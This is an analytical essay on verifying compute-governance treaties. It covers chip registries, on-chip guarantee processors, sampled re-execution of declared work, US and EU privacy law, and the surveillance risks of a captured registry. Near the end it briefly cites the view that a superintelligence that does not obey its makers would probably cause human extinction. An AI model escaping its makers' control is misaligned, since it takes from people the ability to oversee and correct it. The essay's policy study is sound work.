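Publishing a chip's design is of little use if the factory makes something else. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that relies on features inside AI chips. China would have to trust attestations from chips that American companies designed, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

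Baker and colleagues list several research problems, including how to scan a finished chip and check its physical layout against the published design. Checking a whole AI chip would be a huge job because an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a back door might need only a tiny fraction of them. They therefore want small, heavily vetted open-source designs for the security functions alone. They warn that owners might have to replace existing chips that turned out to be insecure.

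Devices outside the chip avoid part of the problem. Baker and colleagues include flexHEGs in this group, along with taps on network cables, because the guarantee processor examines the AI chip's traffic from outside. If the AI chip had a hidden function for sending out secrets, its messages would still have to pass through a much simpler processor that both sides had inspected. This safeguard depends on the seal and the keys, and researchers have repeatedly broken both kinds of hardware protection, including those made by the largest manufacturers.

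### Who signs the updates

This software would need updates, at least to fix security holes, and whoever signs the updates can change what it does. In the flexHEG plan, a guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months or block its chip from working. That would keep old bugs from lingering, but an owner couldn't decline an update without losing the use of the hardware.

Governments have already tried to use a company's signature. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of its iPhone software so that the FBI could guess the passcode of a dead gunman's phone. Apple contested the order. The FBI withdrew its request in March because someone else had opened the phone, and no higher court decided whether the government could force Apple to sign such software.

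A log of releases would expose a secret version like that, but a captured authority would not need secrecy. It could publish version 2 of the treaty's reporting program, with source code that plainly collects customers' names. The registry would then receive the names, and every check would still pass, because outsiders could reproduce the build, the log would list it, and each machine would truthfully attest that it was running version 2.

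Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They advise caution with mechanisms that can also enforce rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. The same requirement makes sense for software updates. If each update needed signatures from three of five governments, a single captured government could not widen what the program collects, but three like-minded governments still could.

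Shared approval creates a risk when software expires. If chips stop working without an update every three months, a group of governments large enough to block approval could shut down everyone's chips by withholding it. Aarne and Petrie suggest extending the current rules when states disagree, and keeping a baseline ruleset as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. If no update could override that baseline, it would be the strongest protection in the design, but it would have to be right the first time. For example, a baseline that guaranteed small users freedom from monitoring could not be tightened later if small runs became dangerous.

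A more modest option is a notice period. Machines could reject any update that had not been in the public log for thirty days, giving customers time to object, go to court or move their work elsewhere. Urgent security fixes would also have to wait, and the published code would show attackers the vulnerability in the meantime. Reviewers could approve a fix early if they agreed that it collected nothing new, but the decision would then depend again on people who could be co-opted.

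The risk is greater if the same authority can also switch chips off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he plans to propose licences for operating advanced chips, with a check before each chip can connect. Whoever issued those licences could stop a university from using its chips as easily as they could stop a smuggler.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can avoid much of this chain by repeating a random sample of the declared work on a trusted cluster, as in Shavit's scheme and the cable-tap design. If the results match, inspectors don't need to trust the software that wrote the log.

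The inspector needs to repeat only a small sample of the declared work. Suppose the owner of a thousand H100s declares 29 days of work, about 690,000 chip-hours, in one-hour pieces. The inspector repeats 690 of them, or 0.1 per cent, which a trusted server with eight H100s could do in under four days. If 1 per cent of the declared pieces were false because the chips had been working on something else, the chance of catching at least one would be 99.9 per cent (1 − 0.99^690). That 1 per cent amounts to about 10^22 operations, enough to need approval under the draft treaty. If only 0.1 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 50 per cent.

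These figures assume that repeating an honest computation gives the same result, which AI chips don't guarantee. Computers round their numbers, so the order of a sum can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up huge numbers of values in an order that can vary from run to run, and the small differences accumulate during training. Inspectors must either require a fixed order, which can slow the work, or accept results that are only close, which leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues discuss ways of controlling this variation for finished models.

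Repeating a declared job also can't reveal whether its label is accurate. An owner could submit a climate simulation with a model-training routine buried in the code, and the trusted cluster would reproduce it exactly. Baker and colleagues list testing for such deceptive code and data as an unsolved problem. An owner could also overstate how long a job takes. If a job reported as taking an hour really takes forty minutes, the chips are free for other work for twenty minutes, so inspectors also need a good estimate of how fast each job should run.

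Repeating a sample of the work on a trusted cluster replaces one privacy risk with another. The owner's machines do not need a permanent reporting agent, and the two sides have to vet perhaps a few dozen chips instead of millions. But the cluster has to process the real work, which for a chatbot includes what people typed, so it needs all the protections of an information barrier.

An inspector who could choose which jobs to check could pick a particular journalist's. The two sides can prevent this by choosing the sample at random. Each commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which pieces the cluster repeats, so neither side can control the result. A government inspecting companies at home could skip this step, just as it could choose its own questions.

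## Legal limits on what a registry may collect and do

A government inspecting domestic companies can choose whom to inspect and what to ask unless the law limits it. In the United States, the first limits are constitutional. Lu argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that the Fourth and First Amendments restrict what a compute registry could demand. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so investigators usually need a warrant. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the right not to speak.

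### When a cloud provider acts for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A cloud provider that looks through a customer's files for its own reasons can give what it finds to the police without a warrant. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent, and the search must meet the same standard as a police search.

Most of the case law on when a company acts as a government agent concerns images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to look for them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it compared users' files with known images, because no statute required the comparison. Facebook won another case simply by stating that it had "an independent business purpose" for its monitoring. Lu concludes that the 2024 American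 draft rule would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them.

A rule that made providers inspect training data would be harder to defend. As far as the public knows, the largest providers do not inspect it now. They could cite their terms of use, which ban illegal and harmful activity, as a reason for the inspections, but a court might doubt that monitoring begun in response to a new law had a purely commercial motive.

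Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a program has flagged but no employee has checked. A classifier used to detect large training runs would produce flags of this kind, and most of them could be wrong.

### Encryption and the third-party doctrine

Officials carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Lu argues that encryption strengthens a cloud customer's claim to that expectation, much as a lock does for the owner of a briefcase. Customers plainly try to keep others out when they hold their own encryption keys, as the three largest providers allow, and use confidential computing, which hides data even while the chips are processing it.

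The law professor Orin Kerr objected in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from having their letters translated. Lu answers that anyone can learn a language, but a key excludes everyone who doesn't have it. She also notes that the Supreme Court has since paid more attention to how much digital records reveal. Her argument is persuasive, but courts have not settled whether it applies to data in the cloud.

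The larger obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Lu expects it to cover payment details, IP addresses and chip-hours, which providers record in the ordinary course of business. Lu does not expect it to cover encrypted content.

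The third-party doctrine has narrowed since Lu wrote. In *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, police had obtained a warrant for Google's records of which phones were near a bank during a robbery. The government argued that it had not needed one, because users had chosen to turn on Google's location service and the police had looked at only about two hours of data. Six of the nine justices disagreed and held that the police had carried out a search. The majority distinguished location records from bank records and dialled numbers because location records reveal much more and people produce them just by using their phones normally. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the doctrine may not survive for digital information.

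Cloud customers might gain less protection than this suggests. A bill for 400,000 chip-hours resembles a bank record, and hardly anyone needs to rent a cluster to take part in modern life. A year of login times and IP addresses is closer to a location history, so it has a better claim to protection. Not all courts have been moving toward greater protection. Fallon, a lawyer, noted that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

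It is also unclear whether a test with a yes-or-no answer, like those in the schemes for data locality, would count as a search. The Supreme Court has held that a drug dog's sniff of a suitcase is not a search, because it reveals only whether the suitcase contains something illegal. The same reasoning might apply to a sealed cluster that reported only whether a training run broke the law, but it would not apply to one that reported whether a lawful run was large.

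Providers might try to avoid the privacy question by writing consent into their terms of service, but courts disagree on whether this works. One judge held that a Microsoft user had agreed to a scan of his files by accepting the company's terms, while a federal appeals court held that an internet provider's right to read emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy.

The 2024 draft was aimed at foreign customers, who would benefit least from these arguments. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Fourth Amendment to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, and a cloud customer abroad with no other ties to the United States probably could not rely on the amendment either. An American provider could still object on its own behalf.

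### Reports and decryption tools as forced speech

Providers could also challenge a registry under the First Amendment, because a duty to report compels them to speak. Courts let the government require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the duty is not too burdensome. A report that a customer used a thousand chips for 29 days would easily pass, but a report that the customer's model could help with cyberattacks might not, because the provider would have to judge what the model was for, what it could do and which uses were malicious. Lu thinks courts might treat such a report as forced opinion and apply a stricter test.

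To inspect encrypted work, a provider might first have to write a tool that defeats its own encryption. Lu argues that requiring this would also be forced speech. Courts have accepted since the 1990s that code can express ideas, and Lu says a provider's encryption expresses its public promises about privacy, so an order to undermine it would make the company contradict itself. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu expects the government to fail because the tool would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous projects, and the developers of those projects could add their own encryption.

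This is the weakest part of the argument, and a later ruling has made it weaker. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about computer files for printing guns, the Third Circuit excluded from protection "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that a company's protection will depend on how expressive judges find its code. A decryption tool that engineers write under orders, and that nobody else reads, seems about as functional as code can be. The government could add that the provider could still denounce the order in public. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. The 2016 dispute between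 Apple and the FBI ended before a higher court could rule on a similar question.

### The four levels under Lu's test

Lu draws a line between objective figures about usage, which the government may probably demand, and content or subjective judgements, which it probably may not. Applied to the four levels of registry, it gives these results:

| Level | Likely result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips and owners | Allowed, since sellers already record these facts | Few |
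| 2. Clusters | Allowed, as counts and capacities | Inspections of the site would need their own justification |
| 3. Cloud customers | Mostly allowed | Long logs of times and IP addresses, after *Chatrie* |
| 4. Workloads | Total operations allowed; data, code, models and judgements of danger not | Whether a classifier's verdict is a fact |

If a provider can't be forced to report that a job is "probably training", the government could demand the underlying measurements and run the classifier itself. The provider would no longer have to express an opinion, but the registry would receive much more data.

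*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) sets a different limit, suggesting that software on chips should collect only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a run exceeds a threshold. Whether a run exceeds a threshold is usage data, but the weights are the customer's product, and Lu's reasoning would protect them as content if the customer has encrypted them.

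The test has a more basic weakness as a protection against surveillance, because it mostly permits a registry to collect the details that would identify the people behind an exiles' website, such as names, payments and IP addresses. Lu recommends that legislators limit the information regulators may request, but recognises that a registry becomes less useful as it receives less. Ordinary statutes would have to provide most of the protection for Level 3 records.

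### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), written by three of the same co-authors, repeats them and adds that "some things are better ungoverned". The guardrails are principles, so a legislature would have to turn each into rules a court could enforce.

1. **Exclude small-scale compute and chips not meant for AI.** A statute could forbid the registry to receive anything about a customer who uses fewer than, say, 690,000 chip-hours a quarter, enough for about 10^24 operations. Providers would do the counting. The number should be in the statute, because an agency that can change it by regulation can also extend the registry to small users. Sastry and colleagues concede that developers may one day be able to link many gaming chips together, which would make small users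 harder to leave out.

2. **Protect privacy by design.** The statute would list every field the registry may hold, ban all others and limit who can read them. It could also oblige the agency to accept a yes-or-no proof instead of the records wherever a reliable one exists.

3. **Use advance controls only against grave harms.** Governments usually punish harm after it happens. Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls such as licences for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, including catastrophes and threats to national security. "National security" is a very elastic term, so a statute would do better to name the harms, such as help with biological weapons, and to rule out using the registry for immigration or copyright cases.

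4. **Review the rules at least once a year.** The review would cover the thresholds, the list of controlled chips, the methods of detection and whether the system is working. The precedent that Sastry and colleagues cite is the American programme for dangerous germs and toxins, whose list the government must by law review every two years. Reviews can widen a registry as well as narrow it. A statute could guard against this by letting the agency raise a threshold on its own but requiring a vote of the legislature to lower one.

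5. **Add substantive and procedural safeguards.** The suggestions include public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, an internal inspector general, an advocate for consumers, appeals to the courts and public reports. Appeals are useless to people who never learn that an official looked them up, so the statute would also have to require that someone tell them, perhaps after the investigation has ended.

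### Purpose limitation in Europe and the United States

Purpose limitation is the most direct legal safeguard against function creep. It allows an organisation to use data only for the purpose for which it collected them, or for a compatible one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has imposed this rule on companies and most public bodies since 2018. A separate EU law covers police use of data.

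The United States has no equivalent general rule. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share records about individuals, but it lets them share records for any "routine use" that they have announced and consider compatible with the purpose for which they collected the records. It also covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not protect the foreign cloud customers who interest the Commerce Department. Narrower statutes, such as the one on tax secrecy, have recently provided less protection. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants clearer limits on how the government may use the data it holds, and a ban on government purchases of bulk data from brokers. Without such a ban, an agency that could not lawfully demand usage records might buy them.

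Purpose limits would matter especially for reverse searches, in which investigators start with a trait and look for everyone who matches it. With a registry, they could find out within seconds who rented more than 500 chips last March. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points out that the US government's AI framework has no rules for these searches.

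European law has large exceptions too. A government can pass a law allowing a new use of data for purposes such as fighting crime or protecting national security. The main difference is that European courts then ask whether the new use is necessary and proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications, though not their content, for six months to two years. A Level 3 registry that logged every cloud customer would face the same objection. But in 2020 the court accepted that governments may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited period when there is a serious threat to national security, and a government could easily describe advanced AI as one.

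### Deletion, expiry and inspectors

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping personal data and requires only that it be kept no longer than necessary, but courts have sometimes set specific limits. EU countries used to keep airline passengers' records for five years, until the Court of Justice in 2022 limited this to six months unless there was objective evidence that a passenger posed a risk. A compute registry could adopt a similar rule and delete each customer's file after six months unless a named official had recorded a reason to keep it.

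A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The best-known American example is section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the section several times while most of the public knew nothing about the programme, which Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. When the section next expired, in June 2015, Congress replaced it with a system in which the telephone companies kept the records and the agency needed a court's approval for each search term. The expiry date forced a vote, but it made a difference only once voters and legislators knew what the power was for. A sunset clause for a registry should therefore come with public reports and require the registry to delete its records when the power lapses, so that the database does not outlast the legal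 authority for it.

Independent inspectors can check whether officials obey these rules, provided the government can't remove them. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early, at the end of 2011, and the Court of Justice found this unlawful in 2014. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice, and a judge ruled that September that he had broken the law. Neither ruling put anyone back in office. A registry would be safer if its inspectors answered to several bodies, such as a court and the opposition in parliament, so that no one person could dismiss them all.

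### Records about companies

Most entries at Levels 1 and 2 would be about companies, which privacy law hardly covers. The GDPR protects only living people, so Northgate, the company in the earlier example, could not use it to object to a record of its chips, although its finance director could object to a record of his home address. The US Privacy Act also excludes companies.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice protected the privacy of companies' true owners by striking down a rule that had opened registers of their names to the general public. OHGOOD, a proposed chip registry that would at first be fully public, would have to withhold those names in Europe.

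The US Constitution gives companies some protection against government demands for their records. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a hotel must first have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. Four years later, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb hand over data about its hosts every month. A cloud provider's customer list is very similar to a hotel register, and a compute registry would need regular bulk reports like those the New York law required. However, the Supreme Court has upheld a law that makes banks keep records and report some transactions, and supporters of know-your-customer rules would cite that precedent.

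Once the government has a company's records, secrecy laws protect them better than privacy laws do. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year. But the offence covers only disclosures that the law does not authorise, so Congress could permit agencies to share a chip register, as could a valid regulation in some cases.

### Law compared with architecture

A captured legislature can repeal a legal limit in a day, but the government still can't use records that were destroyed or never collected. When Congress suspended the confidentiality of the American census in 1942, the Census Bureau still had the names on file, so the Secret Service could ask for them.

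Google's location records illustrate both kinds of protection. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first warrant for all the phones near a crime scene in 2016 and more than 11,000 such warrants in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the records from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. The court's ruling came almost a year later and will probably not help Okello Chatrie, the man convicted of the robbery, because American courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant.

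But the ruling applies to every company, while Google's redesign covered only one service. The UNC School of Government notes that other apps, including the Starbucks app, still collect customers' locations. Google also made the change voluntarily and could reverse it.

Technical limits vary widely in how long they would last. Whoever signs software updates could remove a software limit within weeks, perhaps faster than a parliament could change the law. A limit built into chips might last about five years, until owners replaced them. Deleting records is permanent but does not stop new collection.

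Law can also restrict how people use an answer after it leaves the system. Suppose an inspector learns, through a flawless zero-knowledge proof, that Northgate exceeded its limit. No code can stop the inspector from telling a competitor, or a minister from using the fact to threaten the company. But a statute can make both acts crimes, and a court can award damages. A court can also exclude the evidence from a trial, which would remove much of the reason to misuse the registry.

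Legislators can combine legal and technical limits by writing the registry's architecture into the statute. For example, a law could forbid the registry to hold customers' names in readable form. A government that wanted the names would then have to change the law and rebuild the system, which would give opponents time to notice.

### An international registry with no court above it

National courts generally can't hear cases against an international organisation, because treaties give it immunity. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would verify a compute agreement and why anyone should trust them, and existing agencies have only partial answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed annex on confidentiality and a commission to settle disputes about leaks. The director-general of the organisation that implements it can punish staff and waive their immunity so that a national court can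 try them. But under the annex, the organisation is not liable when its inspectors breach confidentiality, so a company that lost a secret could sue only the individual inspector.

Authoritarian governments have repeatedly used Interpol, which circulates police alerts among almost 200 countries, to pursue political opponents abroad. People can complain to an independent commission, whose decisions bind Interpol and can require it to delete a file. A compute registry could have a similar tribunal, open to companies and individuals as well as states, but the tribunal could not make a government delete a copy it had already downloaded.

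National and regional courts can also put pressure on an international body by controlling what their own governments do for it. In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. He could not challenge the Security Council in any court. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European order against him because he had not been able to defend himself. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2012 it took Kadi off the list.

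European law could give courts similar influence over a compute registry. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations as well as to foreign countries, so a court could stop European providers from sending customers' details to a registry with poor safeguards. Courts would have less influence if most of the records came from American providers, because American courts have no comparable rule.

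## What the protections cost, and whether a registry is worth its risks

Federation, data locality, auditable code and legal limits all reduce the information available to someone who captures a registry, but they also give an honest inspector less information or make the inspector wait longer for it. How many violations would be missed depends on the kind of violation, so this section compares how four systems would handle two examples, a diverted shipment of chips and a secret training run.

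The four systems are a central database, a federation of national registers, local logs with proofs, and inspection without a registry, in which inspectors choose sites using satellite images and reports from informants and intelligence agencies. Nobody has timed these systems on real chips, so the delays in the tables are estimates based on how the designs work.

### A diverted shipment

Suppose a server maker ships 2,000 H100s, worth about $60 million, to a data centre in Malaysia, and a reseller sends them to China instead. On the usual assumptions, the chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about two weeks.

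| System | What inspectors find, and when | What escapes them | What a captor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | An unconfirmed delivery, after about a week | Chips that a dishonest buyer confirms | A map of most large owners' chips |
| Federation | A mismatch between two countries' registers, within days if they compare entries automatically | Chips that the receiving government helps to hide | One country's map, and its right to query the others |
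| Local logs and proofs | Chips that fail a location check, days or weeks after they should be running | Chips whose stolen keys answer from a decoy | A directory of serial numbers and owners |
| Inspection, no registry | Chips that an informant points out, after months or never | Most shipments that nobody reports | Notes on the sites inspectors have visited |

With a central database, inspectors would soon catch a careless smuggler, because the buyer has to confirm each delivery. A buyer who is part of the scheme will confirm it anyway, so inspectors would have to visit the buyer's site to check. If 500 sites in the region hold advanced chips and inspectors visit 50 a year at random, they have a one-in-ten chance of visiting that site in any given year.

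Location checks improve those odds even when the smuggler keeps the chips offline, because inspectors can treat a missing response as a warning sign. They need a list of the chips that ought to be running to know which responses are missing. If chips at ten honest sites also fail to respond, the inspectors have eleven sites to visit instead of 500.

Federation and data locality therefore change who holds the list of chips, but both still require a list. It contains mostly commercial and strategic information, which even rivals sometimes share. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk that this would make them easier to target. Inspectors also don't need the names of any cloud customers to find a missing shipment. A Level 1 registry provides most of what they need to detect this violation,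 and its protections have few drawbacks.

### An undeclared training run

Suppose Northgate, the company in the earlier examples, trains a model with 10^25 operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit. It rents 10,000 H100s for 29 days from clouds in three countries and says it is simulating the climate. The verifier questions any customer who uses more than a million chip-hours in a quarter.

| System | What inspectors find, and when | What escapes them | What a captor gains |
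|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | A customer over the limit, about five days into the run | Runs on unregistered chips, or with a provider's false bills | Names, payments and usage of cloud customers everywhere |
| Federation with a quarterly joint sum | The same customer, up to three months after the run begins | Customers with several identities | One country's customers, but no readable joint figures |
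| Local logs and proofs | Traces of the run, about a month after it ends | Forged transcripts and well-disguised training | The chip directory and some hashes, plus any transcripts within reach of the local police |
| Inspection, no registry | A large, busy site, perhaps at a yearly review | Most rented or scattered chips | Inspectors' notes and intelligence files |

The central database is much faster here. Ten thousand chips use a million chip-hours in 100 hours, so daily reports from providers would show Northgate crossing the threshold on the fifth day. The inspector would then have more than three weeks to ask questions before the model is finished. In the federation, a run that began on the first day of the quarter would end about two months before the providers added up their figures.

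Under federation, a smaller run might escape detection. If Northgate needed only 1.2 million chip-hours and used half just before the end of a quarter and half just after, each quarter's total would be 600,000. The providers could prevent this by calculating the total for the previous 90 days every week, which would also cut the delay for the larger run to less than two weeks. But the holders would then receive 52 answers a year instead of four, giving them more chances to work out each other's sales. The calculation takes little compute, so much of the delay comes from the timetable rather than from federation.

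Delay matters more for some purposes than for others. An export official can prosecute a smuggler months later, but inspectors enforcing a treaty to prevent dangerous models must detect a 29-day training run before it ends. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control the use of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures. A slow system that protected privacy well could therefore lead to closer monitoring of ordinary users if it failed to stop one such model.

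None of the record-based systems would catch Northgate if it trained on chips missing from the records. Five shipments like the one to Malaysia would give it all 10,000 chips.

### The weakest check decides

This connection between missing chips and secret training is central to the analysis by Baker and colleagues, who divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance that this task catches the cheating.

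Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of undeclared runs in known data centres but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters. A careful cheat would build a hidden cluster and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught. If the inspectors monitor cloud customers more closely and raise the 95 per cent to 99, the cheat's risk is still 30 per cent. A verifier in this position should improve its list of chips before it collects more detail about customers. Improving the list is also less intrusive, so for a while the better choice for verification is also the better choice for privacy.

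Baker and colleagues would look for hidden clusters mainly by following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and might exempt people who buy only a few. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. They treat searches of suspicious sites as only a supplement, because a state could build a data centre underground or underwater, or spread its training over many small clusters. Inspection without a registry protects privacy best of the four systems, but a determined state could probably evade it.

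### How ready the parts are

Some of these systems could start soon, and others may never work. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
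| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, KYC checks, software location checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, proof of training, the flexHEG guarantee processor, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed |

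The ratings reflect Ansari's own reading of published work rather than a panel's judgement. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms have two ratings. For example, classifiers that recognise AI training are rated deployable among cooperative customers but only near-term against customers who try to fool them.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A domestic regulator can rely on bills, customer checks and the courts, but rival states need methods that work without trust. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification, and four of them require R&D: counting operations on the chip, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which could begin now, and controls on chipmaking, which are partly in force. Ansari also considers registries and power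 monitoring well suited to treaties, so the mismatch is less complete than the paper's summary suggests.

Governments could build the database years before its best technical protections against surveillance exist. Chip registries and customer checks need only engineering, while most of the hardware that would let owners prove compliance without handing over records still needs research. Ansari recommends starting international work on registry standards and customer checks now, so that the institutions are in place when the hardware is ready. That makes sense for verification, but until then the people in the records would have to rely on the law and on cryptography that already runs on ordinary computers, such as secret sharing and simple proofs about bills.

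Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them after another 4 years. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Governments can impose them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and large training runs are easy to spot. Ansari suggests that this period could end as early as 2032 on a pessimistic view, or about 2036 on an optimistic one.

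These dates are very uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that expert estimates for verification built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Software can be deployed sooner. Ansari rated software location checks as near-term in April 2026, and by the end of November Nvidia was requiring many foreign cloud companies to install its monitoring tool, which estimates chips' locations. Monitoring reached customers quickly because a supplier wanted it, and the privacy protections have no comparable sponsor.

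The hardware can be useful without being unbreakable. Ansari notes that a state laboratory can cut open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. A state would more likely tamper with a design or a factory, so that every chip carried the same flaw. Ansari proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering leaves evidence that someone can find later.

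Institutions may take longer to build than technology. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate states. Krawec considers itemised hardware inventories much less feasible than Ansari's rating for registries suggests, because no international body has the power to demand them. The most promising tool in the analysis is a shared database of news reports, research papers and company announcements about AI, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. Anyone who seized it would gain little that was not already public, but inspectors could not use it to find a project that nobody had written about.

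### Watching machines or watching people

Baker and colleagues' six proposed verification layers are also at very different stages of development. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four of their verification tasks, so any complete layer could verify an agreement alone, with the others as backup. Three layers depend on hardware, and three on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

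The technical layers would be expensive as well as slow. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors would avoid the need to replace chips, but close accounting might require one device per chip, or millions in total. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could use them at short notice.

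Whistleblower protections would work better when more people know about a violation. The papers on OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. If a government limited the project to twenty carefully chosen people, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

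These layers show why surveillance would continue without a registry. A state that can't count its rival's chips will try harder to recruit the rival's engineers and read their messages. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. If governments would otherwise keep a list of scientists, a hardware registry may be the milder option.

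### The fear of permanent tyranny

Some opponents of a global regime object more to the power needed to enforce the rules than to the records. They argue that a pause in AI development would be hard to end, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. Temporary bans can become permanent. Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Other bans have stayed temporary, such as the 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering, which scientists soon lifted.

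While the pause lasted, every country would be tempted to break it, since advanced AI could make a country rich and powerful. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being one. On this view, only an authority strong enough to overrule any state could enforce the pause. As computing became cheaper, that authority would have to watch smaller and smaller machines. If it turned oppressive, no rival power would be left to resist it or to shelter people who fled, so the tyranny might never end.

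The same critics reject the usual comparison with nuclear inspections. Uranium in large quantities is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can control it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips are general-purpose tools, so close control over them affects everyone who uses them. The critics add that no known technique can single out dangerous work and leave the rest private. Sealed clusters and proofs of training are attempts to do this, but both still need research. This argument applies more to severe controls than to keeping records, and some people who make it accept export controls and KYC checks.

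The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a related case in June 2026, after the AI company Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a pause. The group thinks a pause would fail because rival governments would not trust each other enough to stop, would not want foreigners inspecting their best technology, and could not punish a large country that cheated. It says a successful pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

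It is hard to argue strongly both that a regime would be too weak to enforce its rules and that it would be powerful enough to police the world. The more plausible danger is that a treaty fails at its main purpose after the signatories have already built the database, installed the monitoring equipment and passed the laws. Each government could still use these at home.

### The case for accepting the risk

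In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse central control of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they believe the present course carries a far greater risk of the same kind. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. If it did not obey them, Scher and colleagues think it would probably lead to human extinction. A halt would give governments time to prepare for both possibilities.

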